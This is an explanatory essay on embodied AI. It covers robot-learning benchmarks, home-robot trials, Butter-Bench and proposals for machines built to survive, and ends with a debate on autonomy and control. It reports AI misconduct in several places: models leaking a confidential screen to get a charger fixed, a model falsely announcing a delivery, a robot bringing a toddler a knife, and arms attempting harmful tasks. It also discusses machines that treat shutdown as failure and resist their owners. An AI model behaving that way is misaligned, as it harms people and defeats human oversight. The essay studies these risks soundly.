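The action expert starts with random numbers and corrects them in small steps. During training, the algorithm mixes a command *a* from a demonstration with random noise ε to get tε + (1 − t)a, where t is the share of noise, and the network learns to estimate the difference ε − a. Suppose the demonstrated gripper command is 0.6 and the noise is −1. An equal mix is −0.2, and the difference is −1.6. Subtracting half of that difference from the mix gives −0.2 + 0.8 = 0.6, the demonstrated command.

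The robot system in *Toward the Era of Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026) plans 50 commands and carries out up to 32 of them, at 30 a second, before it takes another picture. If a glass starts to slip just after a picture, the model may not react for about a second. Animals have faster layers of control for such moments. Fellous and colleagues note that the spinal cord works in milliseconds, while the cortex plans over much longer periods.

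A single picture can also be ambiguous, because a closed cupboard looks the same whether or not the robot has put the plate inside. *WAM is capable in BEHAVIOR-1K* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2026) therefore adds pictures from the previous two seconds and a running estimate of how far the task has progressed. It uses a world action model, which is related to the VLA and learns to predict the coming video as well as the commands.

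### Homes that the training left out

Physical Intelligence tested its model π0.5 on chores such as putting dishes in a sink, in three real homes that were not in its training data. That data included about 400 hours of wheeled robots doing housework in roughly 100 other homes. The company reported that the model did about as well as a version that was also trained in the test homes. This suggests that training in many homes can replace training in the home where the robot will work. But three homes is a small sample, and the company scored its own robot, giving credit for each completed step.

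Figure, a Californian maker of humanoid robots, published a larger test in September 2026. According to Market Business News' *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*, Figure's Helix 2.5 model finished the job in 56% of trials in 30 unfamiliar homes. The chores were tidying living rooms, folding towels and making beds. The robots had already practised these chores elsewhere, so only the homes were new. Figure reported the results itself, and the article doesn't give the number of trials. If the rate held for each of three separate chores, the robot would finish all three about 18% of the time.

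Google DeepMind said in March 2025 that its Gemini Robotics model more than doubled the performance of other leading vision-language-action models on a test of generalisation. This is the developer's own claim, and the comparison doesn't show how far an owner could rely on the model. In *HomeBody* (Huh, Gu and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra directs a humanoid robot in an unfamiliar kitchen by choosing among ready-made skills for walking, picking things up and opening drawers. The robot throws out spoiled cartons and fetches medicine it saw earlier that is now out of view. The demonstration shows that this approach can work but doesn't establish how often it does.

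Companies selling home robots seem to expect failures. 1X lets owners of its NEO robot book a remote human expert for unfamiliar or complicated tasks. This is sensible for customers, but it means a person can step in when the robot fails.

### A hundred chores in simulation

Simulation allows far more trials than real homes do. The 2026 BEHAVIOR Challenge, a contest organised at Stanford University, set 100 household tasks, from turning on a radio to cooking a meal, in seven simulated houses. Entrants could train on 200 demonstrations of each task. A run is a full success only if the robot meets every condition of the goal within 1.5 times the average human time.

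The most reliable figures come from official tests on layouts that the organisers withheld. The BEHAVIOR Challenge's *Challenge Leaderboard* lists 12.4% as the best result in 2025, on 50 tasks. Second place in 2026 went to He and colleagues, with 41.2%. Other teams scored their own systems. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026) describes one such system, in which Astra processed demonstrations in its context window and then controlled the robot.

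| System | Who tested it | Runs | Full successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best official result of 2025 | Organisers | 500 | 12.4% |
| He and colleagues, 2026 | Organisers | 2,000 | 41.2% |
| Larchenko and colleagues, 2026 | Its developers | 1,000 | 27.3% |
| *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* | Its developers | 100 | 37% |

The improvement in a year is large, even though the two contests used different sets of tasks and the later one allowed less time. The 50 tasks common to both years allow a closer comparison. On those tasks, the average score of Larchenko's team, which won in 2025, rose from 0.260 to 0.371. This score gives credit for completing part of a goal.

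However, *Task adaptation of Vision-Language-Action model* (2025), the team's report on its winning entry, explains that the test runs moved the relevant objects and the robot's starting position but drew both from the same distribution as the demonstrations. A robot could therefore pass by coping with a plate that had moved ten centimetres, without being tested in a new home. When tasks are narrow and well practised, robots are already close to perfect in simulation. *Off-Policy RL with Online Inference Tuning* (2026) reports that Larchenko won another contest with 99.3% success across 1,000 unpublished starting positions for each task.

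Long chores are harder partly because one mistake can end them. Larchenko and colleagues found that a single failed grasp ended many runs, and that the demonstrations contained almost no examples of recovering from one, since people who record demonstrations try to do the job properly. When the team added recordings of recoveries for turning on a radio, a specialised model's success rate rose from about 50% to between 60% and 75%. Making such recordings for all 100 tasks would have taken too long.

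For 14 tasks, the team gave Astra the whole job. Astra first practised each task in a separate simulated layout, where it could save the scene, try one part, check which goals it had met, compare its movements with a person's and start again. It then wrote a procedure for later use, while its weights stayed fixed. During the test, Astra chose targets, such as a position for the gripper, and an ordinary control program moved the joints.

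Astra's average score on those tasks was 0.639, against 0.108 for the learned policy. The comparison favors Astra, because the team picked tasks on which the policy was weak and Astra had usually done better in trials. The simulator also paused while Astra was thinking, whereas a real pan would have kept burning. A typical run took about 17 times as long as the events it simulated and cost tens of dollars. Practice carried over to new layouts only some of the time. During the last two days, Astra succeeded on 8 of 17 first attempts.

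Using a reasoning model to direct learned skills also helped in *Cracking Mobile Manipulation* (2026). Across five BEHAVIOR tasks, with every system starting from the same scenes, π0.5 alone completed 7 of 100 runs, a rival system, Harness VLA, completed 14, and the paper's own system completed 37. But Larchenko's team saw no clear gain when Astra took over only after the learned policy got stuck. On two tasks that required attaching parts precisely, the combined system scored zero in all eight layouts. After each intervention, control returned to a policy that couldn't do the precise step.

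### Comparisons across laboratories

Robots from different laboratories are hard to compare. *X2Real* (2026) points out that hardware, rooms and test procedures differ, and that few laboratories own enough robots to run large trials. An 80% success rate in one laboratory might therefore be less impressive than a 50% rate in another.

*RoboArena* (2025) avoids this problem by not using a standard table. Evaluators at several universities choose their own scenes and tasks, run two models one after the other without knowing which is which, and say which did better. Many of these comparisons are combined into a ranking. The range of scenes makes the ranking harder to game, but the top model can still fail most of the time.

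*VLA-REPLICA* (2026) uses a cheap setup that other laboratories can copy exactly. The team tested seven models on real robots in more than 800 trials of 90 seconds each. ACT, an older method that doesn't build on a language model, succeeded in 18% of trials under familiar conditions and 8% under changed ones.

π0.5 has also had outside testing in simulation. In *Embodied Interpretability* (2026), it always took the meat off a grill and never got a ring onto a square peg, although both tasks were in its training. Its average on tasks it had not seen was 24%. It could turn off a light and close a microwave, but there were also failures at closing a laptop and turning on an oven. The movements in these tasks are similar, so the model's failures would be hard for an owner to predict.

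In September 2026, the company Robocurve tested three models on a pair of real robot arms. The tasks were ones a safe robot should refuse, such as putting a screwdriver into a toaster, but the results also show how often each model finished what it attempted. According to Tom's Hardware's *AI-controlled robot arms attempted harmful tasks 97% of the time*, Astra completed 60 of 97 attempts and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 completed 34 of 80. MolmoAct2, a model built for robots, completed 6 of 71, and none of 100 on an earlier Robocurve test with stationery. About 8% of the trials with dangerous tasks ended because an arm overheated, so in those trials the system also failed to keep an essential variable, its temperature, within limits.

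### A language model in charge of a simple robot

Many robots divide the work between a language model that plans and a vision-language-action model (VLA) that controls movement. *Butter-Bench* (Sharrock, Petersson and colleagues, 2025) was designed to test the planner alone, so it used a robot with wheels and a tray but no arms. The language model's overall task was to bring someone butter in an office. It could drive the robot, take photographs, look at a map, send messages and return to the charging dock.

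Each model tried six tasks five times. Three people did the same tasks through a web page, without knowing the building or the tasks beforehand. The table shows the best model, a Google model with extra training for robots, and the people.

| Task | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini ER 1.5 | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the delivered packages | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Work out which package holds the butter | 40% | 40% | 100% |
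| Notice that the recipient has moved | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Wait until the recipient has taken it | 20% | 0% | 67% |
| Plan a long route in short stages | 40% | 20% | 100% |
| Do the whole delivery | 40% | 0% | 100% |
| Average | 40% | 27% | 95% |

None of the six models detected that the recipient had left their desk. Grok 4 announced a delivery and sent the robot back to its dock six seconds later, before anyone could have picked up the butter. Claude Opus 4.1 scored 60% on route planning, but Sharrock and colleagues attribute this to luck. Models chose points in a straight line through walls, and the robot sometimes drifted around a corner during the failed attempts. The models date from 2025. Each task had five runs, so one lucky run raises a score by 20 percentage points.

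Some of the failures could have destroyed the robot. One model tried to drive it down stairs because nobody had told the model that the robot had wheels. Once the team explained this, the model avoided stairs that it recognised. Another time, a model moved closer to some stairs to photograph them as a warning to people, misjudged the distance and drove off the edge. Designers can mention stairs in a robot's instructions, but they can't list every object that might be dangerous to a particular body.

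The best-known incident happened while the team was still building the test. Claude Sonnet 3.5 was controlling a robot whose battery was down to 19% and whose dock had stopped working. At first the model responded sensibly, checking the battery, trying again to dock, and recommending that someone inspect the dock and move the robot by hand. But the system kept sending the same instruction to dock. After more than 20 failures, the model was producing pages of jokes about existential crises, a mock therapy session and lyrics for a musical about docking.

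The model had already made its most useful suggestion, and nobody had acted on it, so the later text doesn't necessarily show panic. It looks less like the behavior of an animal running out of food than like the case of the closed vending business, where a model also answered a repeated prompt with an increasingly dramatic story. Claude Sonnet 4, a newer model, only used more capital letters and emojis after each failure.

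Sharrock and colleagues then deliberately tested models with a low battery. They told the models that the charger was broken and offered to fix it in return for information from a confidential screen. Claude Opus 4.1 sent a picture, though it may not have understood what the picture showed. GPT-5 refused to send one but revealed the laptop's location. Either model might have done the same with a full battery, so this is weak evidence that the threat of losing power changed their behaviour.

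### Whether text and images help a robot act

The most direct test of whether web data helps is to train the same network twice on the same robot recordings, once from scratch and once after it has learned from the web. Google DeepMind did this in 2023 with RT-2, an early VLA. The network trained from scratch did very badly with unfamiliar objects and surroundings, and the pretrained versions did much better. Physical Intelligence later trained a version of π0.5 without the additional web data. The robot was worse at picking out unfamiliar kinds of object by name, but its overall performance on chores was not clearly different. That version still started from a network already trained on text and images, so the test measured only the effect of the additional data.

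Both results come from the developers, but they are consistent with each other. Pictures and captions can teach a model what a colander looks like, though they seldom record how hard to grip one.

Pretraining on data other than text and images seems to give robots more of what they need. Figure's robots succeeded at chores in unfamiliar homes 56% of the time with pretraining on the company's recordings of human behaviour and 9% without it, after the same practice at the chores. *Beyond Data Scaling* (2026) compared two robot models that began with the same sort of text-and-image training. Extra pretraining aimed at robots raised success on short, familiar tasks from 77.5% to 92.5%. On longer tasks with unfamiliar objects, it raised a score that gave credit for each step from 47.5% to 82.5%. The exact gains are uncertain because there were only ten trials per task, but the models clearly still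 had a lot to learn after training on text and images.

In Robocurve's trials, two frontier language models did far better than a model built for robots. Knowledge from text and images probably helped them work out what to do, but they were also much larger and did not have to act quickly. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* found that the way Astra expressed its actions mattered a great deal, and cautions that high-level reasoning may not be enough to handle objects reliably. Larchenko's team similarly found that measuring positions with a depth camera, instead of estimating them from pixels, removed errors of several centimetres. The team thought such changes to the tools mattered more than the wording of the instructions.

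In *RoboHarness* (2026), a general model with simple tools scored 0.87 at picking up rubbish, higher than both leading entries from the 2025 BEHAVIOR contest. It scored 0.40 at turning on a radio, while one of those entries scored a perfect 1. A person wrote a separate prompt for each task, so by Chollet's standard that person deserves some of the credit.

Models can also behave well in text but badly when they control a robot. *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues, 2026) tested five Claude models in everyday situations, first in text and then through a simulated robot. The models behaved well in nearly all the text versions. With the robot, they often misunderstood their surroundings, and Claude Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 runs. The researchers designed the situations to expose failures, so these rates are a poor guide to ordinary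 use. The results do suggest that a model can state in text that toddlers shouldn't have knives and still fail to apply this when it has to recognise the knife.

### Whether robot experience helps with anything else

There is very little evidence that experience in a robot makes a model better at subjects other than movement, mainly because few people have looked. One might expect such an improvement if bodies are important for general intelligence.

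Butter-Bench comes closest to testing whether extra training for robots helps. Gemini ER 1.5, which has such training, completed 8 of its 30 runs, while the general Gemini 2.5 Pro completed 12. The extra training did not visibly help with social judgement, such as waiting for someone to take the butter. But the difference is only four runs, and it could reflect model size, since Google has not said exactly which Gemini model ER 1.5 was built from and ER 1.5's speed suggests a smaller one.

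A better experiment would give one copy of a model a thousand hours in a robot and another copy the same amount of extra video, then ask both to explain why a shelf collapsed or to plan a move to a new house. Nobody appears to have published such a comparison for a leading model. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) describes a test that uses part of this design. Each model practises a task five times with a simulated humanoid, keeps only the notes and code it wrote, and then tries ten new scenes. The test can show whether experience in a body helps with the same task in another room, but it doesn't cover tasks outside robotics.

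Robot training can also remove abilities. A network trained only on motor commands may lose its language abilities, so developers often mix text and pictures back into the training data. Larchenko's team did not need language and deleted all but 256 of the 257,152 entries in its model's vocabulary, so nobody could ask the model what it had learned about kitchens.

### Hours of demonstration

The BEHAVIOR demonstrations average just under six minutes, so the 200 for each task total about 19.5 hours. After training on all 100 tasks, the second-placed system failed more than half its runs. *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026), which describes work with real robots, reports training on more than 100,000 hours of recordings, or over 11 years. It also reports a success rate of 57.4% on RoboCasa365, a set of simulated kitchen tasks that includes combinations absent from the model's training.

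Young animals can manage with much less instruction. In 2005 Ben Kenward and colleagues reported that four hand-raised New Caledonian crows had all learned to get food out of crevices with twigs before they were three months old. Two of them had never seen anyone use a tool. By that age a crow has also learned to fly and feed itself, and it has been alive for about 2,200 hours, many of them spent asleep, compared with the 1,950 hours in the whole BEHAVIOR collection.

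The comparison is unfair to the robot because crows of this species, after millions of years of evolution, inherit a tendency to pick up twigs and poke them into things. It is also unfair to the crow, since the 19.5 hours cover only what people showed the robot, and π0.5 had already learned from a great many pictures and other robots' movements before its first BEHAVIOR task.

Young animals also practise recovering from mistakes. In 2012, Karen Adolph and colleagues recorded toddlers at play and found that they took an average of 2,368 steps and fell 17 times an hour. Toddlers therefore often practise getting up, whereas Larchenko's robot learned from people who hardly ever dropped anything. A robot could get this practice by falling as often, but it would need a body that could withstand the falls or a simulator accurate enough to replace real ones.

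## What a machine built to survive would need

A robot might learn to walk well by falling and getting up as often as a toddler does, but to survive it would also need to determine when to save energy and what to do if its charger disappeared. Researchers have proposed several things a machine would need to survive, from a short list of computations to a new kind of computer. Most of these proposals have only been described in theory or tested in small experiments.

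### Six computations that have to work together

Page began with the psychologist Allen Gardner's rule of thumb that a behaviour is basic if an amoeba could do it. A candidate then had to meet four conditions: an organism can't survive without it, it appears in distantly related species, evolution has preserved it, and it doesn't reduce to others on the list. Escaping from danger failed the last condition because it reduces to judging the threat, locating it, picking a way out and mobilising energy.

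Six computations were left. The examples in the middle column are invented.

| Computation | What it might do in a robot | The fault that Page links to its absence |
|---|---|---|
| Arouse | Spend more power and computing on a difficult slope than on flat ground | A typical language model does about as much work per token on an easy sum as on a hard problem |
| Orient | Look for a charger when the battery is low and for shelter when a seal leaks | Irrelevant text distracts models, because training fixes how they weigh their inputs |
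| Valence | Treat overheating as bad because it damages the robot | Systems exploit gaps in the rewards that designers give them |
| Position | Keep track of where it is, both on the site and in a job | Agents lose their place in long tasks |
| Boundary | Tell its own arm from an object, and its own instructions from a stranger's | Models obey instructions hidden in text from outside |
| Attune | Change its stride as the ground gets softer | A model's weights stay the same after training |

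Engineers have built versions of some of these. Newer language models can spend more steps on harder problems, but Page regards this as an addition to systems that lack the ability at their core. In 2006 Josh Bongard, Victor Zykov and Hod Lipson built a four-legged robot that worked out the shape of its own body by moving and measuring how it tilted. After they shortened one leg, it revised its model of its body and found a new way to walk. Such a self-model is a small part of what Page means by boundary.

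According to Page, a machine needs the six only if it has something at stake, meaning it stops working unless it keeps itself in a suitable state. A robot that must keep its own battery from freezing has something at stake, even if it can't make its own parts, but a thermostat doesn't. Page is less demanding than Jaeger on this point.

The theory's boldest claim is that engineers can't add the six computations one at a time. Page accepts that the theory would be false if they could produce an adaptive machine by building the computations separately, in any order. Switching each computation on or off gives 64 versions of a robot to compare. Suppose all six together let the robot last 30 days longer. The modular approach would be right if each computation alone added about five days, and Page would be right if each alone added almost nothing.

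Page also expects each computation to fail separately and in its own recognisable way, but if a robot without valence can't orient properly either, researchers may struggle to tell which of the two is missing. Nobody has run the experiment or built a machine with all six computations. Page calls the theory a working hypothesis. Page is affiliated with a university and a company, Predaptic.

### Building from parts that look after themselves

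In *Bootstrapping Life-Inspired Machine Intelligence*, Giovanni Pezzulo and Michael Levin take their lessons from how bodies grow. They propose five principles:

- Autonomy comes first. A machine would start with needs of its own and learn by acting on them, and more advanced skills would come later.
- The body assembles itself from active parts. Each module of a robot would sense, decide and act on a small scale.
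- Rebuilding never stops. The machine would keep revising its body, its memories and even some of its goals, while protecting the most important ones.
- Physical limits do some of the work. A leg of the right weight and length needs less control.
- Signals connect all the parts, so a goal set for the whole body can guide modules that know nothing about it.

A body made of active parts can adjust when those parts change size or position. A cross-section of a newt's kidney tubule normally has eight to ten cells around a channel. When experimenters produced newts with larger cells, fewer cells made the same tube, and at the largest size a single cell bent round to form it. A robot with a similar ability could build a working leg from whatever modules it found. Experimenters have also grown tadpoles with eyes on their tails, and the tadpoles could learn by sight although the nerves from those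 eyes ran to the spinal cord and not directly to the brain. A comparable robot would keep working if someone moved its camera from its head to its knee.

Pezzulo and Levin acknowledge that machines are far from this. Modular robots exist, but people make the modules and there are few ways to combine them. Systems can learn continually, but people usually still set their structure and the measure of success. A robot that rebuilt itself from raw materials according to a goal for its whole body would be strong evidence for their approach, particularly if it recovered from damage that disabled an ordinary robot with a better controller.

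A machine's active parts could also work against the whole. *Bootstrapping Life-Inspired Machine Intelligence* describes cancer as cells pursuing their own survival instead of serving the body. A robot's modules might similarly hoard charge that its legs needed. A machine that keeps changing its sensors and program would also be hard to inspect, because the results of a safety test might not apply a few days later. Levin's laboratory receives funding from a company that works on biology-inspired AI, so he has an interest in this approach.

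### Matching a whole animal

In 2023 Anthony Zador and colleagues proposed an "embodied Turing test", which compares the behaviour of an artificial animal, either a robot or a simulation, with that of the real species instead of testing conversation. An artificial beaver might have to build a dam, and an artificial squirrel to jump through trees. Like Brooks, Zador's group wanted to start with the skills that people share with other animals and build the rest on them.

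Researchers have since built parts of such animals. In 2024 Diego Aldarondo and colleagues trained a network to make a simulated rat copy the movements of real rats. Activity inside the network predicted activity in the real rats' brains better than measurements of the movements did. In 2025 Roman Vaxenburg and colleagues published a simulated fruit fly that walks and flies. These are impressive models of movement, but the simulated animals don't have to eat and don't die if they make a mistake. Similarly, passing the jumping test wouldn't show that an artificial squirrel could find enough food to survive a winter.

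The test would therefore need to include finding food, avoiding injury and recovering from it. Fellous and colleagues suggest that a controller for this might combine fast reflexes for a slip or a blow, slower corrections that compare a movement with its intended result, and predictions about what will happen next. It would select a good enough action in time rather than calculate the best one too late. They also propose guiding it with artificial equivalents of pain and pleasure. If machines that passed such tests then learned unrelated skills faster than machines trained directly on those skills, Zador's argument would look much stronger.

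### Computers that die with their bodies

The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton introduced the term "mortal computation" in 2022. Ordinary digital chips behave almost identically, so the same weights work on any of them and a program can outlive the computer it runs on. That uniformity costs energy and requires precise manufacturing. Hinton proposed letting each chip keep its quirks:

1. Cheap analogue hardware carries out the calculations, and no two pieces behave in quite the same way.
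2. The system learns on its own hardware, so its weights come to suit that hardware and no other.
3. Copying the weights to another machine would be useless.
4. When the hardware fails, what it learned is lost unless it has already taught another machine by example.

The usual way of training networks needs an exact description of the calculation, which isn't available for a chip with its own physical quirks. Hinton therefore suggested a method in which each layer learns to respond strongly to real examples and weakly to false ones. It misclassified about 1.4% of handwritten digits, close to the usual method's error rate. But he ran it on an ordinary computer, so the experiment didn't test mortal hardware.

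In 1996 Adrian Thompson, at the University of Sussex, came closer by using artificial evolution to configure part of a real chip to tell two tones apart. The resulting circuit used physical effects that no engineer had planned. Some cells mattered even though they had no apparent connection to the output, and the circuit worked less well when he moved it to another part of the same chip.

The energy saving could be important to a robot. A robot whose body draws 20 W and whose computer draws 60 W can run for five hours on a 400 Wh battery. If a mortal computer did the same work on 5 W, the robot could run for 16 hours. The efficiency of brains suggests that savings on this scale are possible, but nobody has shown them in hardware that could run a general model.

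Mortality itself seems more of a drawback than a benefit, because engineers could no longer copy a skill directly from one robot to another. *Bootstrapping Life-Inspired Machine Intelligence* mentions the advantage of copying but argues that physical limits also help organisms by narrowing the solutions they have to consider. Alexander Ororbia and Karl Friston went further in 2023, linking mortal computation to an organism's need to maintain itself. To support that link, a mortal machine would have to adapt better than a digital one given the same amount of energy, because lasting longer on the same battery would show only that it was efficient.

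### Leaving the design to selection

A designer can also select for survival alone. In Thomas Ray's *Tierra*, a simulation from the early 1990s, programs competed for memory and processing time. Ray started the simulation with a self-copying program of 80 instructions that he had written. Parasites soon evolved that needed only about 45 instructions because they used their neighbours' copying code.

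*Evolutionary Self-Replication as a Mechanism for Producing Artificial Intelligence* (Schmidgall, 2021) applied the idea to Atari games and simulated robots. The self-replicating programs had no reward or objective, and natural selection acted only on their survival. They developed complex behaviour that Schmidgall describes as intelligent and creative. In 2024, Blaise Agüera y Arcas and colleagues at Google started without a self-replicating program. They created a pool of random programs, repeatedly joined two together, ran the result and split it again. In many runs, programs that copied themselves appeared and took over the pool.

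These experiments show that programs can evolve to behave as if they were trying to survive, even though nobody gave them that goal. But selection favours whatever survives in a particular environment, which may be something very simple. Ray's parasites did well by becoming shorter, and could not copy themselves without their hosts. The simulations also supplied all the computing power. Better evidence would be a population that evolved in one simulated world and then, in another with different dangers, outlasted programs that people had trained for general skill.

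### Whether larger models, memory and tools would be enough

In his 2019 essay "The Bitter Lesson", Richard Sutton argued that AI researchers repeatedly build their own ideas about thinking into systems, which are then beaten by general methods with more computing power. By this reasoning, scale may also make a list of six computations or five principles unnecessary. In 2021 David Silver, Sutton and two colleagues argued that maximising reward could be enough to produce the abilities associated with intelligence. In their example, a squirrel must see, climb, remember and plan to get as much food as possible. By the same argument, a machine would develop the abilities its reward required, and nobody would need to build them separately. Page replies that such a reward still comes from outside. However, engineers could tie it to the robot's own charge and temperature, as homeostatic reward does.

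The past year's gains in the BEHAVIOR contest and the frontier models' lead in Robocurve's trials give this view some support. No machine based on a rival proposal has shown comparable breadth.

But people maintained the equipment in all of these tests. A larger model might diagnose a stripped gear and still have no way to replace it. Supporters of scaling can reply that this is an ordinary engineering problem, and that a capable model would be enough if its body had removable parts, spares and an arm that could reach its own joints. They may be right, in which case a machine built to survive would need a different body from today's robots, but perhaps not a different kind of mind.

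| Proposal | What exists | Result that would favour it |
|---|---|---|
| Page's six computations | Separate versions of some of them | The six together help far more than the sum of their separate effects |
| Life-inspired design | Modular robots and robots made of living cells | A self-assembling body survives damage that stops a conventional one |
| Embodied Turing test | Simulated animals that move realistically | Machines with animal skills learn other skills faster |
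| Mortal computation | Learning methods and small circuits | A mortal machine adapts better on the same energy budget |
| Selection among replicators | Programs in simulated worlds | Evolved programs last longer in a new world than trained ones |
| Larger models, memory and tools | Agents and robots that people maintain | Each new model survives longer in the same body, with no change of design |

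These results could occur together. A large model might benefit from a modular body, and cheaper hardware would help almost any robot. Page's proposal and the modular form of scaling conflict most directly, because only Page predicts that separate improvements won't add up.

### Matching remedies to gaps

The evidence is much better for some remedies than for others.

| Missing capacity | Proposed remedy | Strength of the evidence |
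|---|---|---|
| Staying charged when conditions change | Rewards tied to the robot's own state, and a reserve for searching | Good for returning to a known charger, weak for finding a new source |
| Moving despite damage | A store of alternative gaits, or a model of the robot's own body | Good, from repeated tests on physical robots |
| Replacing broken parts | Modules that the robot can swap | Weak, because an operator controlled the swap |
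| Making parts | Machines that fabricate their own components | Almost none for a complete robot |
| Learning for years | Notes, with slower changes to the weights | Moderate for each method, but none does everything well |
| Working in unfamiliar places | Larger models and more varied robot data | Moderate and improving, though much of it comes from developers |
| Finding new uses for things | General models that can try ideas physically | Weak, because most tests used words alone |
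| Goals that track its own needs | Adjustable set points, valence, or selection for survival | Weak, from simulations and simple robots |
| Thinking on very little energy | Mortal hardware | Weak, from small demonstrations |

Nearly all of this evidence concerns one ability at a time. A robot that can limp, search and take notes may still fail if it must do all three on a low battery, so a test of survival should combine them.

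### A 30-day test

One possible test would put a robot in a fenced half-hectare yard for 30 days, with two sheds, some soft ground and a short flight of steps. Its makers would hand it over before the organisers chose the yard, and it would get no map. It would be allowed to learn and change its own weights, but nobody could advise, repair or restart it. Its computing would have to run on board, because a link to a data centre would make it depend on outside power and technicians.

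The robot carries a 400 Wh battery and uses 20 W when moving and 5 W when resting. Six charging points stand around the yard, each with a sealed store of 1,000 Wh. Even resting for the whole month would take 3,600 Wh, so the robot would have to find at least four of the charging points. If it stayed where it started, its battery would run out in just over three days.

On secret dates, the organisers change two things:

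- They cause one fault from a sealed list, such as a jammed wheel, a loose panel that drags, or a circuit that wastes power. A technician has already checked that the materials in the yard are enough to fix it or work around it.
- They disconnect the charging point that the robot used last, along with any energy left in it. At least 5,400 Wh remains for the month, counting the robot's first charge and what it has already used. This allows about four hours of movement a day if the robot rests the remainder of the time.

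The score is out of 100:

score = 2 × D + 20 × F + 20 × R

- D is the number of days before the robot's charge or temperature leaves its limits for good, up to 30.
- F is the share of its lost efficiency that it has regained a week after the fault, measured in metres travelled per watt-hour.
- R is 1 if it recharges at another point after the disconnection, and 0 if it doesn't.

Suppose a robot travels 50 metres per watt-hour, drops to 20 after the fault and gets back to 35. It has regained half of what it lost, so F is 0.5. If it never finds another charger and stops on day 18, it scores 36 + 10 + 0 = 46.

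Each robot is tested in ten yards because the result from a single yard would depend too much on luck. To pass, it must last the full 30 days in at least eight yards and match the average score of a human comparison group. A robot with a 50% chance of lasting 30 days in each yard would succeed in eight or more only about 5% of the time. The people in the comparison group have never seen the yards and control the same robot in shifts through its own cameras, so the comparison tests the controller separately from the body. The organisers should also enter a simple program that searches in a spiral and parks at the first charger, because the yards are too easy if that program does well.

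Researchers could compare a machine's survival with an animal's without shutting a bird in and injuring it. Wildlife centres already release recovered crows, sometimes in unfamiliar places, and light radio tags could show how many are alive after 30 days. The comparison would be rough, because the crows could fly away and would face predators.

The same yards could help researchers decide between the proposals. They could switch off Page's computations one at a time, or put a newer model in the same robot and change nothing else. *Bootstrapping Life-Inspired Machine Intelligence* recommends studying machines this way, by disturbing them, changing the conditions and analysing how they fail.

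Passing the test would show that a robot can look after itself for a month in places of this kind. The robot might still not last for years, because gears can take longer than a month to wear out, and it might not cope with snow or the sea. People would still have charged the batteries and made the spare parts, and the robot might have no wish to continue. Failing would be weak evidence of what machines could never do, particularly if human operators controlling the same body also failed.

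### Whether anyone should build one

Bruiger (2018), in *Should Machines Be Tools or Tool-Users?*, argues against building fully autonomous machines. Unlike a tool, which serves its user's purposes, such a machine would have its own values and needs. People could control it only as they control animals or other people, by working against its priorities. Bruiger thinks the point of no return comes when a machine can both reprogram itself and modify its body. He would avoid machines that modify or reproduce themselves "at all costs", because they might compete with living things for resources even if they never became conscious.

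He also doubts that they would be useful. In a later paper, *What Is Intelligence in the Context of AGI?*, he points out that a self-driving car needs only to be reliable enough, which engineers can achieve by improving it as a tool. Giving it a will of its own might make it less reliable. This argument is convincing for a car, because there is usually a mechanic nearby who can repair it.

A machine can gain some autonomy without its owners losing control, though Bruiger treats autonomy and control as a direct trade-off. A robot that changes its own wheel is more autonomous than one that waits for a technician, yet both can have the same off switch. The trade-off is much harder to avoid if the robot judges everything by its own persistence, as Page's valence requires, because being switched off would then count as a failure. Judging everything this way might do more than any other feature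 to make a machine adaptive, but it could also make the machine resist its owners.

Dennett's warning applies even to machines without that feature, since an agent may need to keep running to finish almost any task. His solution, as Millhouse and colleagues summarize it, is to have AI systems propose plans and have people evaluate the plans and choose. This arrangement would suit a warehouse robot, which can wait for an answer, but it would work badly for a machine that has seconds to react or is too far away to ask.

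The AI researcher Dan Hendrycks argued in 2023 that competition will make AI systems selfish even if nobody wants this. He reasoned that systems vary, some spread more than others, and later versions inherit features from earlier ones, so natural selection will favour those that look after themselves. In *The Selfish Machine*, Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich reply that dogs and cattle also meet those conditions, but breeders choose which animals reproduce and can select docile ones. They argue that AI development resembles domestication more than evolution in the wild, because developers likewise decide which systems to copy, and can borrow good ideas from rivals or redesign a system completely.

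The comparison is reassuring only while people choose the systems and can recognise what they are choosing. A developer may select a system that seems obedient because it behaves well during tests. Boudry and Friederich also set aside arguments like Dennett's, which don't depend on evolution. Selection among self-replicating programs has no human breeder, which is the situation Boudry and Friederich consider dangerous. It seems reasonable to keep such experiments in sealed simulations and away from agents that can use the internet.

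Self-maintaining machines would be most useful in places that people can't easily reach. In November 2023 the space probe Voyager 1 began sending unreadable data. Engineers traced the problem to a faulty memory chip and moved the affected code elsewhere, but it took five months to get readable data again, partly because messages took more than 22 hours to reach the probe. A probe that could diagnose its own memory might have lost much less time. A probe exploring an ocean under the ice of a distant moon might not survive a wait of even a few hours.

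NASA tried a limited version in 1999, when its Remote Agent software took control of the Deep Space 1 probe for short periods. It dealt with three simulated faults, including a thruster that wouldn't fire. A flaw in the software kept it from shutting down the engine on time, and people on Earth had to step in.

A probe like this needs to manage its power, work around faults and perhaps replace parts. It doesn't need to reproduce, gather more resources than its mission requires or value its own survival above the mission. Its designers could also make it obey a shutdown command and stop on a set date. The same limits would suit robots that inspect the seabed or work inside damaged nuclear plants. Within these limits, self-maintenance seems worth developing, because the machine can look after itself and still remain a tool.
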